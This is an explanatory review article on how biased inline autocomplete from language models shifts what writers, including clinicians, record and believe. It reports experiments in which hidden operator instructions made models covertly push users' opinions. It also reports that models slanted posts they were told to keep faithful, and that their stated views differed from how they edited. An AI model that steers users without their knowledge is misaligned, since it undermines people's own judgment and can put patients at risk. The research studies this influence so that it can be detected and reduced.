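# How inline text suggestions steer the judgments of professionals who accept them

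## What inline suggestions are and what counts as steering

An inline suggestion is text that software proposes at the cursor while a person writes, and that enters the document only if the writer accepts it. Email programs and word processors made the feature familiar. Some hospitals now have it in patient records, where the unfinished sentence may be a diagnosis, so it matters much more whether the suggestion changes what the professional concludes.

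In an invented example, a doctor in a crowded emergency department has just examined a 52-year-old man and begins her note with "chest pain, likely". When she stops to think, the software shows "musculoskeletal" in grey after the cursor. The word here means a strained muscle or a sore rib joint, which is harmless. She presses the Tab key to accept it, and the word turns black.

The suggestion may change three things: the words in the note, the doctor's private view of what is wrong with the man, and her next decision, which here is whether to order a heart tracing and a blood test for heart damage or to send him home with painkillers. One can easily change without another. She may press Tab because the word is near enough, but keep a heart attack in mind and order the blood test anyway, so that only the words change. She may come to believe the word while the department's rules require the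 test for every patient with chest pain, so that her view changes but the decision does not. She may even delete the word, type "cause unclear", and still worry a little less than she would have without the suggestion. A change in the words alone can still do harm, because the colleague on the next shift reads the note and doesn't know what else she was considering.

Researchers can measure these outcomes separately. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran an online experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an opinionated model, a language model whose operator has set it up to suggest text favouring one side of a question. Independent judges rated the opinions in the posts, and participants later answered a survey about their own views. Both the posts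 and the reported views changed. A change in the view a person reports after writing is called an attitude shift. The participants were ordinary writers, not clinicians treating patients. Evidence about the step from text to decision comes from clinicians using an older kind of machine. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken finding of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients were then given unnecessary heart-rhythm and blood-thinning drugs.

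The recorded judgment is the conclusion a professional enters in the record, such as a diagnosis, an assessment or a score. The unaided judgment is the conclusion the same person would have reached without seeing any suggestion. Steering is a difference between the two caused by the content of the suggestion. The definition uses the record because other people can inspect it. The professional's private view helps explain why the recorded judgment changed, and the decision is what affects the patient.

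### From pause to keypress

The editor that Jakesch and colleagues built waits until the writer has stopped typing for 750 milliseconds. It then sends the text so far to a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting likely next words. About a second and a half after the writer stops typing, a suggestion appears in grey at the cursor, letter by letter, with small random delays that imitate a person typing. The writer can press Tab to accept one word at a time, or another key to request a different suggestion.

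The model also receives text that the writer never sees. In this experiment, the editor placed a hidden instruction before the participant's words, telling the model to explain why social media is good, or why it is bad. That instruction was too weak. When a participant argued hard for the other side, the model's continuations went along with the participant, so the researchers had the editor insert a second hidden instruction just before the latest sentence. If a model tends to follow a writer who has already taken a position, its own leanings will show most when she hasn't, as when the doctor has written only "chest pain, likely".

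Very little typing can determine what a model suggests. Satheakeerthy, Jesudason and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, had a model complete the plans for 20 eye-clinic patients and compared the results with the plans a doctor had written. The doctor had discharged one of these patients, but the model suggested "D/c", short for discharge, only after the researchers typed the letter D.

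The closest example in routine use to the chest pain case is software at the eye clinic of the University of Freiburg in Germany, which Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*. It uses the patient's record to complete the last section of the discharge letter, which states the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. The hospital tuned the model on about 80,000 of its own old letters. Doctors accept the grey text by the word or sentence with a keystroke, or dismiss it by continuing to type. Of 27 junior doctors, 11 chose to keep using the software, and users accepted 30.9% of suggestions on average, with individuals ranging from almost none to all. Users' writing sped up by 7.2 words a minute, against 2.6 for the others, and senior doctors did not send users' letters back more often. Heilmeyer and colleagues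 did not measure whether the diagnoses changed, and they acknowledge that a count of returned letters does not directly assess whether a letter is correct.

Three neighbouring kinds of software are easy to confuse with this one:

- Drafted text is a whole note, reply or report that software writes for a person to edit and sign. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, offers a feature that listens to the visit, drafts the note and queues up orders.
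- Text on request also lands at the cursor, but only after the clinician asks. In Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for clinicians, the user selects a passage and types or speaks an instruction.
- A separate advice panel gives its opinion outside the document. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor who takes the history, does the tests and then consults such a system about a patient with chest pain. It returns a 76% likelihood of one condition, 13% of another and 11% for the rest.

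Holm and colleagues suggest that overruling the panel may feel to the junior doctor like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone. Few people would feel that way about autocomplete. An inline suggestion appears in grey in the middle of the doctor's own sentence, without percentages or a list of alternatives. It has less authority than the panel, but it also does less to remind her that she is taking advice.

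### Why consent does not settle the matter

Inline suggestions are passive in one respect, which is that no suggested text enters the note unless the doctor accepts it. In a drafted note, a wrong sentence stays until somebody deletes it. Requiring the doctor to accept each suggestion therefore helps keep out words that nobody chose.

The doctor's decision to accept or reject the grey word governs only what enters the document. She has already read the word by the time she decides. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (2024) reports a user study that compared how long people took to type the same next key, after the same letters, with and without a suggestion on the screen. Correct suggestions slowed them by about 9 milliseconds and incorrect ones by about 50. The delays are tiny and the typists were not clinicians, but people evidently take in suggestions that are no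 use to them.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary writers using an opinionated model felt in full control because they could, in principle, always edit the text. Yet the suggestions often set the direction that the writers went on to develop. In the logs of 1,291 writing sessions, topics that had appeared in the suggestions tended to turn up in the finished essay, even after the researchers allowed for text that the writer had accepted outright. No consent mechanism covers this influence, because it can occur without the writer accepting anything.

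A keypress is also a poor record of what a person agreed to, because the log shows the same Tab whether the writer had already reached that diagnosis, thought it was close enough, or hadn't considered it but found it plausible. Agreement means little if the writer cannot tell a good suggestion from a bad one. Satheakeerthy and colleagues marked six of their model's 20 plans as unsafe. For one patient, the doctor planned an eye-pressure check within a week, while the model proposed continuing treatment and a review in three months. A writer could miss the problem because the model's plan reads like an ordinary eye-clinic note.

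The doctor who signs the note is responsible for it, but who is responsible for a diagnosis is a separate question from what caused it. A designer who wants fewer wrong diagnoses needs to know what caused them.

### Anchoring, premature closure, automation bias and defaults

Four older ideas help to explain how a word that the doctor is free to ignore could still move her.

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information you see and adjusting too little afterwards. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.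 If a number from a wheel can anchor people, a plausible diagnosis presumably can too. The doctor who starts from "musculoskeletal" may move towards "possibly cardiac" as she recalls the man's smoking, but stop short of where she would have started without the suggestion.

Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before checking it against the alternatives. Anchoring distorts how a doctor weighs what she knows, while premature closure stops her from finding out more, such as whether the pain spread to the man's arm. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students 12 written patient cases. Some cases contained a striking but misleading detail, such as an old prostate cancer in a man who actually had cirrhosis of the liver. When the detail came at the start, average accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11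 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the students spent less time on each word of the case. When it came at the end, accuracy fell to 0.17 and reading time did not change significantly. The researchers had told the students to work fast and that first impressions are often right, which may have enlarged the effect. The shorter reading time could also mean that students were skimming for confirmation.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the American regulator of medical devices, warns that the bias grows when there is no time to consider other information, and distinguishes two errors that result from it. A commission error is following machine advice that is wrong, as when the doctor accepts "musculoskeletal" despite an abnormal heart tracing. An omission error is missing something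 because the machine did not mention it, for example if the software completes her plan with "painkillers, see family doctor" and she forgets the second blood test she normally orders.

A default is the option that takes effect unless somebody changes it, and it can strongly influence what people choose. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, includes a study that used a default to prompt a platelet count after blood transfusions. Orders rose from 7% of patients to 59.4%, then dropped to 7.5% when the researchers reversed the setting. The effect was smaller in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, a randomised trial covering 21,331 prescriptions, where a default of 10 opioid tablets raised the share of prescriptions for 10 or fewer by 7.6 percentage points.

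People may not notice a default's influence, either. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2023), in *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, interviewed 16 surgeons after their hospital had quietly cut the default for young tonsillectomy patients from 30 doses to 12. Ten had written prescriptions for 12 doses, but none had noticed the change. One said it had altered their prescribing, but "not with my knowledge".

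Jakesch and colleagues liken suggestions from a language model to defaults, which is only partly right. Both make one option easier to choose, but a default takes effect if the user does nothing, while an inline suggestion must be accepted. A doctor can accept the suggestion "musculoskeletal" with one keypress instead of typing fifteen letters, but she must type any other diagnosis herself.

### What has to be true for a suggestion to steer

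None of this shows that the grey word steered the doctor. For that, four things must hold:

- She took the word in. At Freiburg, doctors could type on while the software was still generating, so some suggestions may never have had a reader.
- Her judgment was still open to change when the word appeared. A design that makes users think before they see or accept advice, which researchers call cognitive forcing, tries to make this condition fail.
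- Left alone, she would have recorded something else. If she was about to write "musculoskeletal" anyway, the software saved her some typing and steered nobody.
- The content of the suggestion made the difference. If any grey word at all would have hurried her into the same careless note, the interface has a fault, but a different one.

The acceptance rate, the figure that suggestion software logs most easily, does not measure steering. Suppose a doctor accepts 31 suggestions in 100 notes, and in 28 of those cases she would have reached the same conclusion herself. In two other notes she rejects the suggestion but records a diagnosis she would not otherwise have considered. The acceptance rate is 31%, but the steering rate is 5%, because the suggestions changed her conclusions in three notes where she accepted them and two where she rejected them. Either rate could change without the other.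 The steering rate cannot be calculated from the log, because once a doctor has seen a suggestion, nobody observes what she would have concluded without it.

Steering can also lead professionals to the right answer. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 senior medical students prescribed for invented patients on a simulated system. Compared with no alerts, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. The tonsillectomy default cut the number of opioid doses by 29.2%, and patients reported no worse pain control. If the software had suggested "cardiac" to a doctor who was about to send home a man having a heart attack, that would also have been steering, and it would have been welcome.

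So a designer needs to know the direction of the effect as well as its size, and an average can hide both. For example, a tool that corrects four diagnoses and makes four others wrong has steered eight notes without changing overall accuracy.

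## How far biased autocomplete moves what people write and think

Logs can't show what a writer would have judged without suggestions, but an experiment can estimate this for a group. Researchers randomly assign people to write with or without suggestions, so the two groups start out alike on average. The judgments of the unassisted group then provide an estimate of what the assisted group would have judged without help. In the large experiments described here, members of the public, rather than professionals doing their jobs, wrote short pieces online about questions such as social media or the death penalty. The results are still useful to a designer because the researchers measured the writers' own views as well as their words.

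### Reviews of restaurants and films

Researchers were studying slanted predictive text well before ChatGPT. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos built a phone keyboard that suggested phrases for restaurant reviews. They trained it on equal numbers of reviews at each star rating, from one to five, to keep it neutral, but its phrases still leaned towards praise. At the start of a sentence, people judged the keyboard's phrase more positive than what the reviewer had actually written there in 164 of 263 cases. Single-word suggestions showed no clear tilt.

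The researchers then deliberately biased the keyboard's suggestions toward praise or criticism and asked 38 people to write four reviews each, two of good experiences and two of bad ones. They called the suggestions "shortcuts" so that participants would not take them as hints about what to write. Judges scored the positive content of each review from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 when the keyboard favoured praise and 0.98 when it favoured criticism. That gap was about three quarters as large as the difference associated with one extra star in the writer's own rating. Negative content hardly differed, perhaps because even the keyboard biased toward criticism still suggested more praise than complaint.

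Participants also gave each restaurant a star rating before and after writing. Ratings rose by 0.27 stars after they used the favourable keyboard and by 0.1 after they used the critical one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The wording had changed, but the study, with 38 participants, was too small to show whether opinions had also changed slightly.

Film reviewers in a small pilot seemed to keep their opinions despite biased suggestions. Bhat, Agashe and Joshi (2021), in *How do people interact with biased text prediction models while writing?*, gave six people an editor whose inline suggestions were positive, negative or neutral. Readers who saw only the finished reviews guessed the writers' ratings to within one point in all six cases. Most of the writers sensed the slant, and they often accepted a phrase and later deleted it. Six people are too few to estimate the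 size of an effect. The writers had watched the film and said they had decided what to write before they started, which may be why the suggestions changed their opinions so little.

Suggestions can also change writing without favouring a side. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos found that people wrote shorter image captions with predictive text and used fewer words that the system had not predicted.

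### Is social media good for society?

Jakesch and colleagues' social media experiment was the first large test of whether suggestions change writers' opinions on a public question as well as their text. Participants saw a page that imitated Reddit and wrote at least five sentences in reply to a post. A control group of 507 people wrote without help, 508 wrote with OpenAI's language model GPT-3 set up to praise social media, and 491 wrote with the same model set up to criticise it.

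The hidden instructions worked, though less well in the middle of a sentence. Of the suggestions that supplied a full sentence, 86% favored the intended side, compared with 62% of those that finished a sentence the participant had begun.

The researchers split the posts into 9,223 sentences and asked 500 judges to label them. The control group argued that social media is good in 28% of its sentences and bad in 38%, with the rest arguing both or neither. Participants with the favourable model were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical model were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad.

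These ratios come from a logistic regression, which compares odds. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Doubling them is a smaller change than doubling the percentage, but still a big one for a tool that only suggests words. Doubled odds would raise the share of sentences in favour of social media from the control group's 28% to about 44%, and the share against from 38% to about 55%.

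Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, wrote about 25% jointly with the model, and accepted 11.5% whole. About one person in four accepted no suggestions, while one in ten let the model write more than three quarters of the post. People whose own views probably matched the model's accepted more suggestions than people who disagreed with it.

The participants were online workers paid $1.50 for about six minutes' work, so some may have accepted suggestions just to finish quickly. Jakesch and colleagues checked this by comparing fast and slow writers. They scored each post from -1 (social media is bad) to 1 (social media is good). Overall, each assisted group differed from the control group by about 0.29. The difference was 0.38 among people who wrote for less than 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, which was still statistically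 significant. This suggests that haste enlarged the effect but doesn't fully explain it, although participants chose their own pace and slow writers may differ from fast ones in other ways. Professionals can be rushed too, and a doctor with a full waiting room also has reasons to accept suggestions quickly.

A supervised experiment gives some further reassurance. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 undergraduates to each write a career plan for an invented student, in a laboratory where they could not use other AI tools. The profiles were identical except for the student's name and pronouns. Some participants wrote alone, some with a neutral AI assistant, and some with an assistant secretly instructed to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs.

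The researchers measured the share of sentences in each essay that described its subject as independent and goal-directed. Without AI, that share was 12 percentage points higher in essays about men than in essays about women. The gap was 24 points with the slanted assistant and 3 points with the neutral one. In the slanted group, 71% of the essays recommended a job that matched the stereotype, significantly more than in either of the other groups. A career recommendation is closer to a recorded judgment than a social media post is, because it is a conclusion about a particular person. But the students consulted a chatbot in a separate exchange and had to send it at least three messages, so the experiment is better evidence about slanted assistance in general than about inline suggestions.

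### From the post to the writer's own view

Some time after the writing task, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether social media is good for society overall, to see whether their own views had moved as well. In the control group, 35% said it was and 33% said it was not. Of those who had written with the favourable model, 45% said it was good. Answers shifted the other way among those who had written with the critical model.

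The usual measure for such a shift is Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. For the favourable model d was 0.22, so the group's average answer moved by about a fifth of that spread. If answers followed a bell curve, the average person who had used the model would rank about 59th among 100 unassisted people ordered from least to most favourable, compared with 50th if the model had no effect. For the critical model d was 0.19.

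Both effects on the writers' views are small by the usual convention. The effect size for the posts was 0.5, which Jakesch and colleagues call large and most textbooks would call medium. The text therefore moved more than twice as far as the writers' views, and anyone reading the posts would have overestimated how much the writers had changed their minds.

Participants may have guessed the experiment's purpose and tried to oblige. To make this less likely, the researchers did not ask the main question straight after the writing task. They also asked people what they thought the study was for, and only about 14% mentioned an effect of the assistant on opinions. The favourable model raised the share of people calling social media good by ten percentage points, so guessing could explain the whole increase only if most of that 14% had changed their answer to what they thought the researchers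 wanted. Some people may have sensed the purpose without being able to state it, but this seems unlikely to account for the whole result.

Few participants noticed that the suggestions were one-sided. Of the participants whose views the model supported, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those whose views it contradicted, 30% said so, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced. Only about 20% of the people who disagreed with the model thought it had influenced their argument, compared with 34% of those who already agreed with it. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether a tool has swayed them.

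Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the writing task, because stating a view might have committed people to it. Instead, they asked participants afterwards what they had thought beforehand. Those recollections also differed between the groups, by 0.14 standard deviations, even though participants were randomly assigned to a model. Some people may have adjusted their memory of their old opinion to fit the new one. Because no opinions were recorded before the task, the 2023 data cannot show whether any individual changed their mind.

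### Opinions measured weeks in advance

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, some of whom were on the 2023 team, filled that gap with two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The experiments involved 2,582 people (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them with the Tab key. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the question about testing among questions on unrelated topics. On a five-point scale, the people who had seen the suggestions were nearly half a point more favourable to testing than the unassisted group.

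According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, 1 on that scale meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes. A shift of nearly half a point covers a little over a tenth of the scale, as if almost half the people had moved one step towards yes and the rest had not moved. The 2023 survey shift was about a tenth of its own, shorter scale, so the two effects are about the same size.

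A third group in the first experiment saw no suggestions but read a fixed list of the model's arguments for testing before they wrote. Their views moved less than those of people who saw suggestions. Both groups met the model's case for testing, so information alone does not seem to explain the effect. But people may have skimmed the list once, whereas suggestions keep appearing where the writer is looking. The difference could come from repetition and attention as much as from anything special about writing with a machine.

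Roughly 30% of those who saw suggestions accepted none, and their views shifted too. This may be the study's most important result for designers, because these people's acceptance rate of zero would not reveal the shift. The study randomly assigned who saw suggestions, but participants chose whether to accept them, so those who accepted none may have differed from the control group from the start. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted less of what it suggested. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing would have included more opponents of testing than the control group did, which would have made the shift towards testing look smaller than it was. The shift is therefore probably real, although its exact size is uncertain.

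The second experiment added the missing baseline by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Williams-Ceci and colleagues then had each person write about one of four topics, either with suggestions from GPT-4, a newer model, or with none. According to Cornell's press release, *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026), the suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and on voting rights for people with felony convictions. A participant who typed "In my view" on the death penalty might see an argument that it violates the American constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

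People's views moved towards the model's side compared with weeks earlier, while the control group's stayed the same. Jakesch and colleagues had chosen social media as a topic partly because few people hold entrenched views on it, and had left open whether the effect would extend to subjects on which people have firmer views. Many Americans have firm opinions on the death penalty, and the press release reports shifts across topics and political leanings.

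How long the shift lasts is unknown. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, and Jakesch and colleagues expected the change in their participants' views to be temporary. Jakesch and colleagues also noted that their experiment could understate the problem, since each person used the model once, while people use real tools every day. Repeated exposure might strengthen the effect, or writers might get used to the suggestions and stop reading them. A single session cannot show which. The uncertainty matters a great deal for politics, where an opinion has to last until the election to affect a vote. It matters less for medical records, because a doctor may sign the note and order tests or send the patient home within minutes of seeing the suggestion, before the shift has faded.

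### Warning people about the slant

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased and told others immediately after it, but neither warning reduced the shift. Warnings should help if people are swayed because they don't notice the slant, and the researchers expected them to, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Naaman said, as quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

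The result is discouraging, but it does not show that every warning is useless. Science News likens the warning to the line under a chatbot that says it can make mistakes, while Naaman says the researchers told people the assistant was biased. A general caution gives writers little to correct for. They might do better if they knew which way the suggestions leaned, or if the warning appeared beside each one, a possibility Williams-Ceci has raised. The sample was also modest. If the researchers divided the 1,097 participants evenly among an unassisted group, an unwarned group and two warned groups, each had about 270 people, and the study could easily have missed the effect of a warning that removed a quarter of the shift.

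Jakesch and colleagues explained their experiment to participants afterwards and linked to a balanced overview of the arguments. The 1,469 people who completed this debriefing took a median of 109 seconds. Because the message shown after writing failed in the later experiment, the debriefing may not have restored anyone's original opinion.

### Models that nobody slanted on purpose

In nearly all these experiments the researchers deliberately biased the model. Jakesch and colleagues say that they chose a strong bias to test what such a model could do, and that most real tools will be less biased. A hospital's supplier, for example, has no obvious reason to favour one diagnosis over another. The experiments therefore show the effect of a strongly biased tool, and an ordinary product could have a much smaller effect.

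Models favour some opinions over others without anyone telling them to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, and explicitly told them to keep the original voice and meaning. All the models shifted the opinions in the posts, though not on every topic. For example, they tended to make texts more favourable to gun control and less favourable to atheism. Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way, so switching supplier may not remove a slant.

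The models' stated opinions only moderately predicted how they edited. When asked directly, the models expressed favourable views of atheism, yet their edits pushed other people's posts against it. A buyer who asks a model about its views could therefore miss the slant in its suggestions. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied the models' edits without any human writers taking part. An editing tool also has the whole post to work from, whereas an inline suggestion may follow only two or three words.

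In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults, representative of the country in age, gender and race, to write about political proposals. One of three ordinary AI models then wrote its own version of each person's opinion from a rating, some bullet points or the person's full paragraph. Participants could edit this version until it reflected their view, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and mostly in small ways.

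Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI rated the same writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when the writers used it. Similar but weaker distortions appeared even when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from. In a follow-up with new writers, pop-ups warned some of them that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or whether they preferred it to their own.

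The added confidence is probably the more relevant finding for medicine. A model with no preference between diagnoses could still turn a doctor's "possible muscle strain" into "muscle strain". But Röttger and colleagues studied whole paragraphs, which the writer must read and correct. Inline suggestions appear a few words at a time, and writers may catch more or fewer of the changes that way.

In the student experiment, the gap between essays about men and essays about women was smaller with the neutral assistant than with no AI. Hossain and colleagues think a carefully configured model may weaken writers' existing stereotypes. But they also cite an experiment by Baumler and Daumé in which people writing stories kept producing stereotypes even when the predictive text suggested the opposite.

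### How far this carries over to professionals

These participants were all members of the public or students who were giving opinions or doing a set exercise, and no patient depended on the result. A doctor writing up a case of chest pain has trained for years, has examined the patient and will have to answer for the note, so she should be harder to sway than someone spending a few minutes writing about social media. Like the film reviewers who had made up their minds beforehand, she may accept a phrase and then delete it.

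Other differences suggest that a doctor might be swayed more than the participants were. The fastest writers in the 2023 experiment moved the most, and doctors are often in a hurry. She may not have settled on a diagnosis when she starts to type, and research that Jakesch and colleagues cite has found that people rely more on algorithms as decisions become harder. She also has better reason to trust the software than the participants did, if it uses the patient's record and is usually right. The experiments on opinions can't show which of these differences matter more.

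These experiments also can't show whether a shift is harmful or useful. No view on fracking can be marked as correct, so we can't call a move of half a point towards the model an error or an improvement, whereas a blood test can show that a diagnosis of "musculoskeletal" was wrong.

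## How a suggestion enters the writer's reasoning

Scientific American reported that some of the people whose views shifted in the 2026 experiments had used none of the suggested text, so accepting a suggestion can't be the only way it influences a writer's opinion. In the *Reactive Writers* project, Bhat and colleagues studied what else happens between a pause and the next sentence. They interviewed 19 people about a writing session they had just finished, then searched the logs of the 2023 social media experiment for the pattern they had found in the interviews. The participants were ordinary writers recruited online, and they were giving opinions, not writing patient notes.

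### Three steps, seen on a replay

Each of the 19 participants wrote a post with an assistant that either praised or criticised social media, then joined a video call of 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewer replayed the session on screen, including every suggestion, and paused at certain moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, to ask what the writer had been thinking and had planned to write. The replay helps because people remember little about how they composed a sentence, but their explanations still come after the fact. One of the questions, "What did this suggestion make you think?", is also worded as if the suggestion had affected their thinking.

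Psychologists who study writing usually describe a process in which the writer recalls something, puts it into words and then judges the words. The interviewees also began with memories. One thought of friends made during the pandemic, another of a wife who had lost friends in political arguments online. But when they paused to work out the next sentence, the assistant supplied one first, because it waits for a pause to avoid interrupting the typing. Bhat and colleagues call this attention capture. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said a trained writer, who began typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing.

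Suggestions also changed the question writers asked themselves, from what they thought about social media to whether they agreed with the sentence in front of them. The second question takes less effort and is much easier to answer with a yes. Several accepted text because it didn't contradict anything they meant to say. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms of it because "they weren't wrong". Others admired the prose, and one took the vocabulary as a sign of someone who had researched the subject. Some quickly came to trust the suggestions and, after reading the first few in full, began pressing Tab before they reached the end of the sentence.

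Writers may include a suggestion because they agree with it, a step Bhat and colleagues call agreement-governed inclusion. Agreement is a weak filter because there are many true things to say about almost any subject. For example, social media makes some teenagers miserable, and it helps some lonely people find friends. A writer who accepts any true statement the assistant suggests will end up with the assistant's selection of points.

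After accepting a suggested sentence, people edited it to make it their own, which Bhat and colleagues call post-hoc personalisation. They swapped "however" for "but", cut words, and added examples from their lives. One person said of the edits, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently." Another accepted "overall, social media is good for society" but was unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms, so they deleted "overall", leaving "social media is good for society". The same person felt that the accepted text was too general and explained, from personal experience, why it was right.

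Suggestions sometimes influenced writers who rejected them. Two interviewees who disliked the suggestions wanted to argue against them, so the suggestions determined their subject. Three of the 19 interviewees found the assistant constantly intrusive and never came to trust it.

Writers who think aloud as they work give a similar picture, without having to recall their thoughts later. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022) had 14 amateur writers in India review two films, the first without help and the second with an assistant trained on either favourable or hostile reviews. The writers took pieces from suggestions they disagreed with overall, and some changed their plan for the review. Because everyone used the assistant second, practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference between the two reviews. The researchers also noted that a suggestion's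 effect depends on what the writer has in mind when it appears, which can be anything from half an idea to a finished sentence. A writer who already has the sentence ready is presumably influenced least.

### The same steps in the chest pain note

The hypothetical emergency doctor can illustrate the sequence. She has typed "chest pain, likely" and paused because the patient said the pain eased when he sat down, and she is starting to wonder whether that points to his heart. The suggestion "musculoskeletal" then appears. She reads it and doesn't finish considering what the relief from sitting down might mean.

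The clinician now asks whether the suggested diagnosis fits. It does, because her patient moved furniture at the weekend and winced when she pressed on his ribs. A heart problem would fit most of the same facts, but she isn't comparing the two. She presses Tab to accept the suggestion, puts "probably" in front to be careful, and adds the furniture and the sore ribs as evidence. Both details are true and come from her own examination, but the note leaves out that the pain eased when he sat down. She may well remember the diagnosis later as a conclusion she reached from the evidence.

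If she deletes the word instead, she might type "no clear muscle strain", which rejects the software's diagnosis but is still about muscles.

The doctor's training could interrupt the sequence at the second step. Emergency doctors learn to rule out the dangerous causes of chest pain first, so unlike most of the social media writers, she already has a question to check the suggested word against.

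### What the logs add

Interviews with 19 people can't show how common any of this is. After Bhat and colleagues removed incomplete and extreme sessions from the logs, 1,291 remained, and 829 of those involved an assistant.

Writers lost most of the time the assistant saved them to longer pauses. On average, people who had the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions appeared only when the writer had stopped typing, and they were on screen for about 110 seconds per session. To estimate how long people would have paused anyway, the researchers calculated when suggestions would have appeared in the unassisted sessions and arrived at 72 seconds. They attribute the other 40 seconds or so to reading and judging suggestions, though some of it may have been waiting, since the editor revealed each suggestion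 letter by letter.

To trace ideas, the researchers used language models to help sort the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics, such as "loneliness" and "news and learning". "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in the posts written with it. Participants had typed about half of that text themselves.

When a participant had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the post were 3.97 times as high as when they had seen none. The odds that it appeared in text the participant typed were 1.65 times as high. If a topic would otherwise appear in 20 of every 100 posts, the first ratio would raise that to about 50 and the second to about 29.

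The smaller figure is more interesting because it covers words that nobody accepted. But it is a correlation, and it probably overstates the suggestions' effect. The assistant was continuing the participant's own text, so someone who had started on loneliness would tend to get suggestions about loneliness. Both assistants also brought up friends and family, which many people would have mentioned anyway, and the calculation did not adjust for how often a topic comes up unprompted.

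People may also have accepted suggestions before typing their own text. Someone who accepts a sentence about bullying and then types two more about a bullied cousin contributes to the 1.65. We therefore can't use that figure to measure how much suggestions influence people who accept nothing.

The comparison between groups is stronger evidence because assistants were assigned at random, so participants' own interests can't explain the differences. Compared with people who wrote alone, those with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable one devoted more to global connections. Writers with either assistant also covered a narrower range of subjects. These results show that the assistants changed what people wrote about. But because the comparison counts accepted and typed words together, it can't show how much of that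 change came through the writers' own thinking.

Bhat and colleagues say that a more neutral assistant, or one that offered text less often, might have subtler effects.

### Why the writers felt in control

The interviewees were confident that they had been in charge because they could refuse a suggestion, rewrite it, or accept it and delete it later. One noticed drifting from a neutral position but didn't mind, because the words would have been easy to take back. Another denied being influenced "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

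Rejecting some suggestions shows that the writers controlled their wording, but it is weak evidence of which ideas came to mind, because the writers had no say in which suggestions they saw. For example, an assistant might be able to make ten fair points in favour of social media and ten against, but show only the ten against. A writer who rejects five of them for good reasons and accepts the other five has made every decision herself, but her post is still entirely one-sided.

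Bhat and colleagues compare the influence of suggestions to that of newspapers, which political scientists have long thought affect what people think about more than what they conclude. The comparison also applies to medicine, where a doctor can reject the suggestion "musculoskeletal" but can't reject the omission of "cardiac", because nothing on the screen shows that it was left out.

The feeling of control may even add to a suggestion's influence. Bhat and colleagues cite research on self-persuasion, in which people are moved more by arguments they produce or develop themselves than by someone else's, especially when they feel free. They suggest that personalising a suggestion could have a similar effect, but they did not test this. A large experiment on students who argued against their own views also casts doubt on whether feeling free strengthens self-persuasion.

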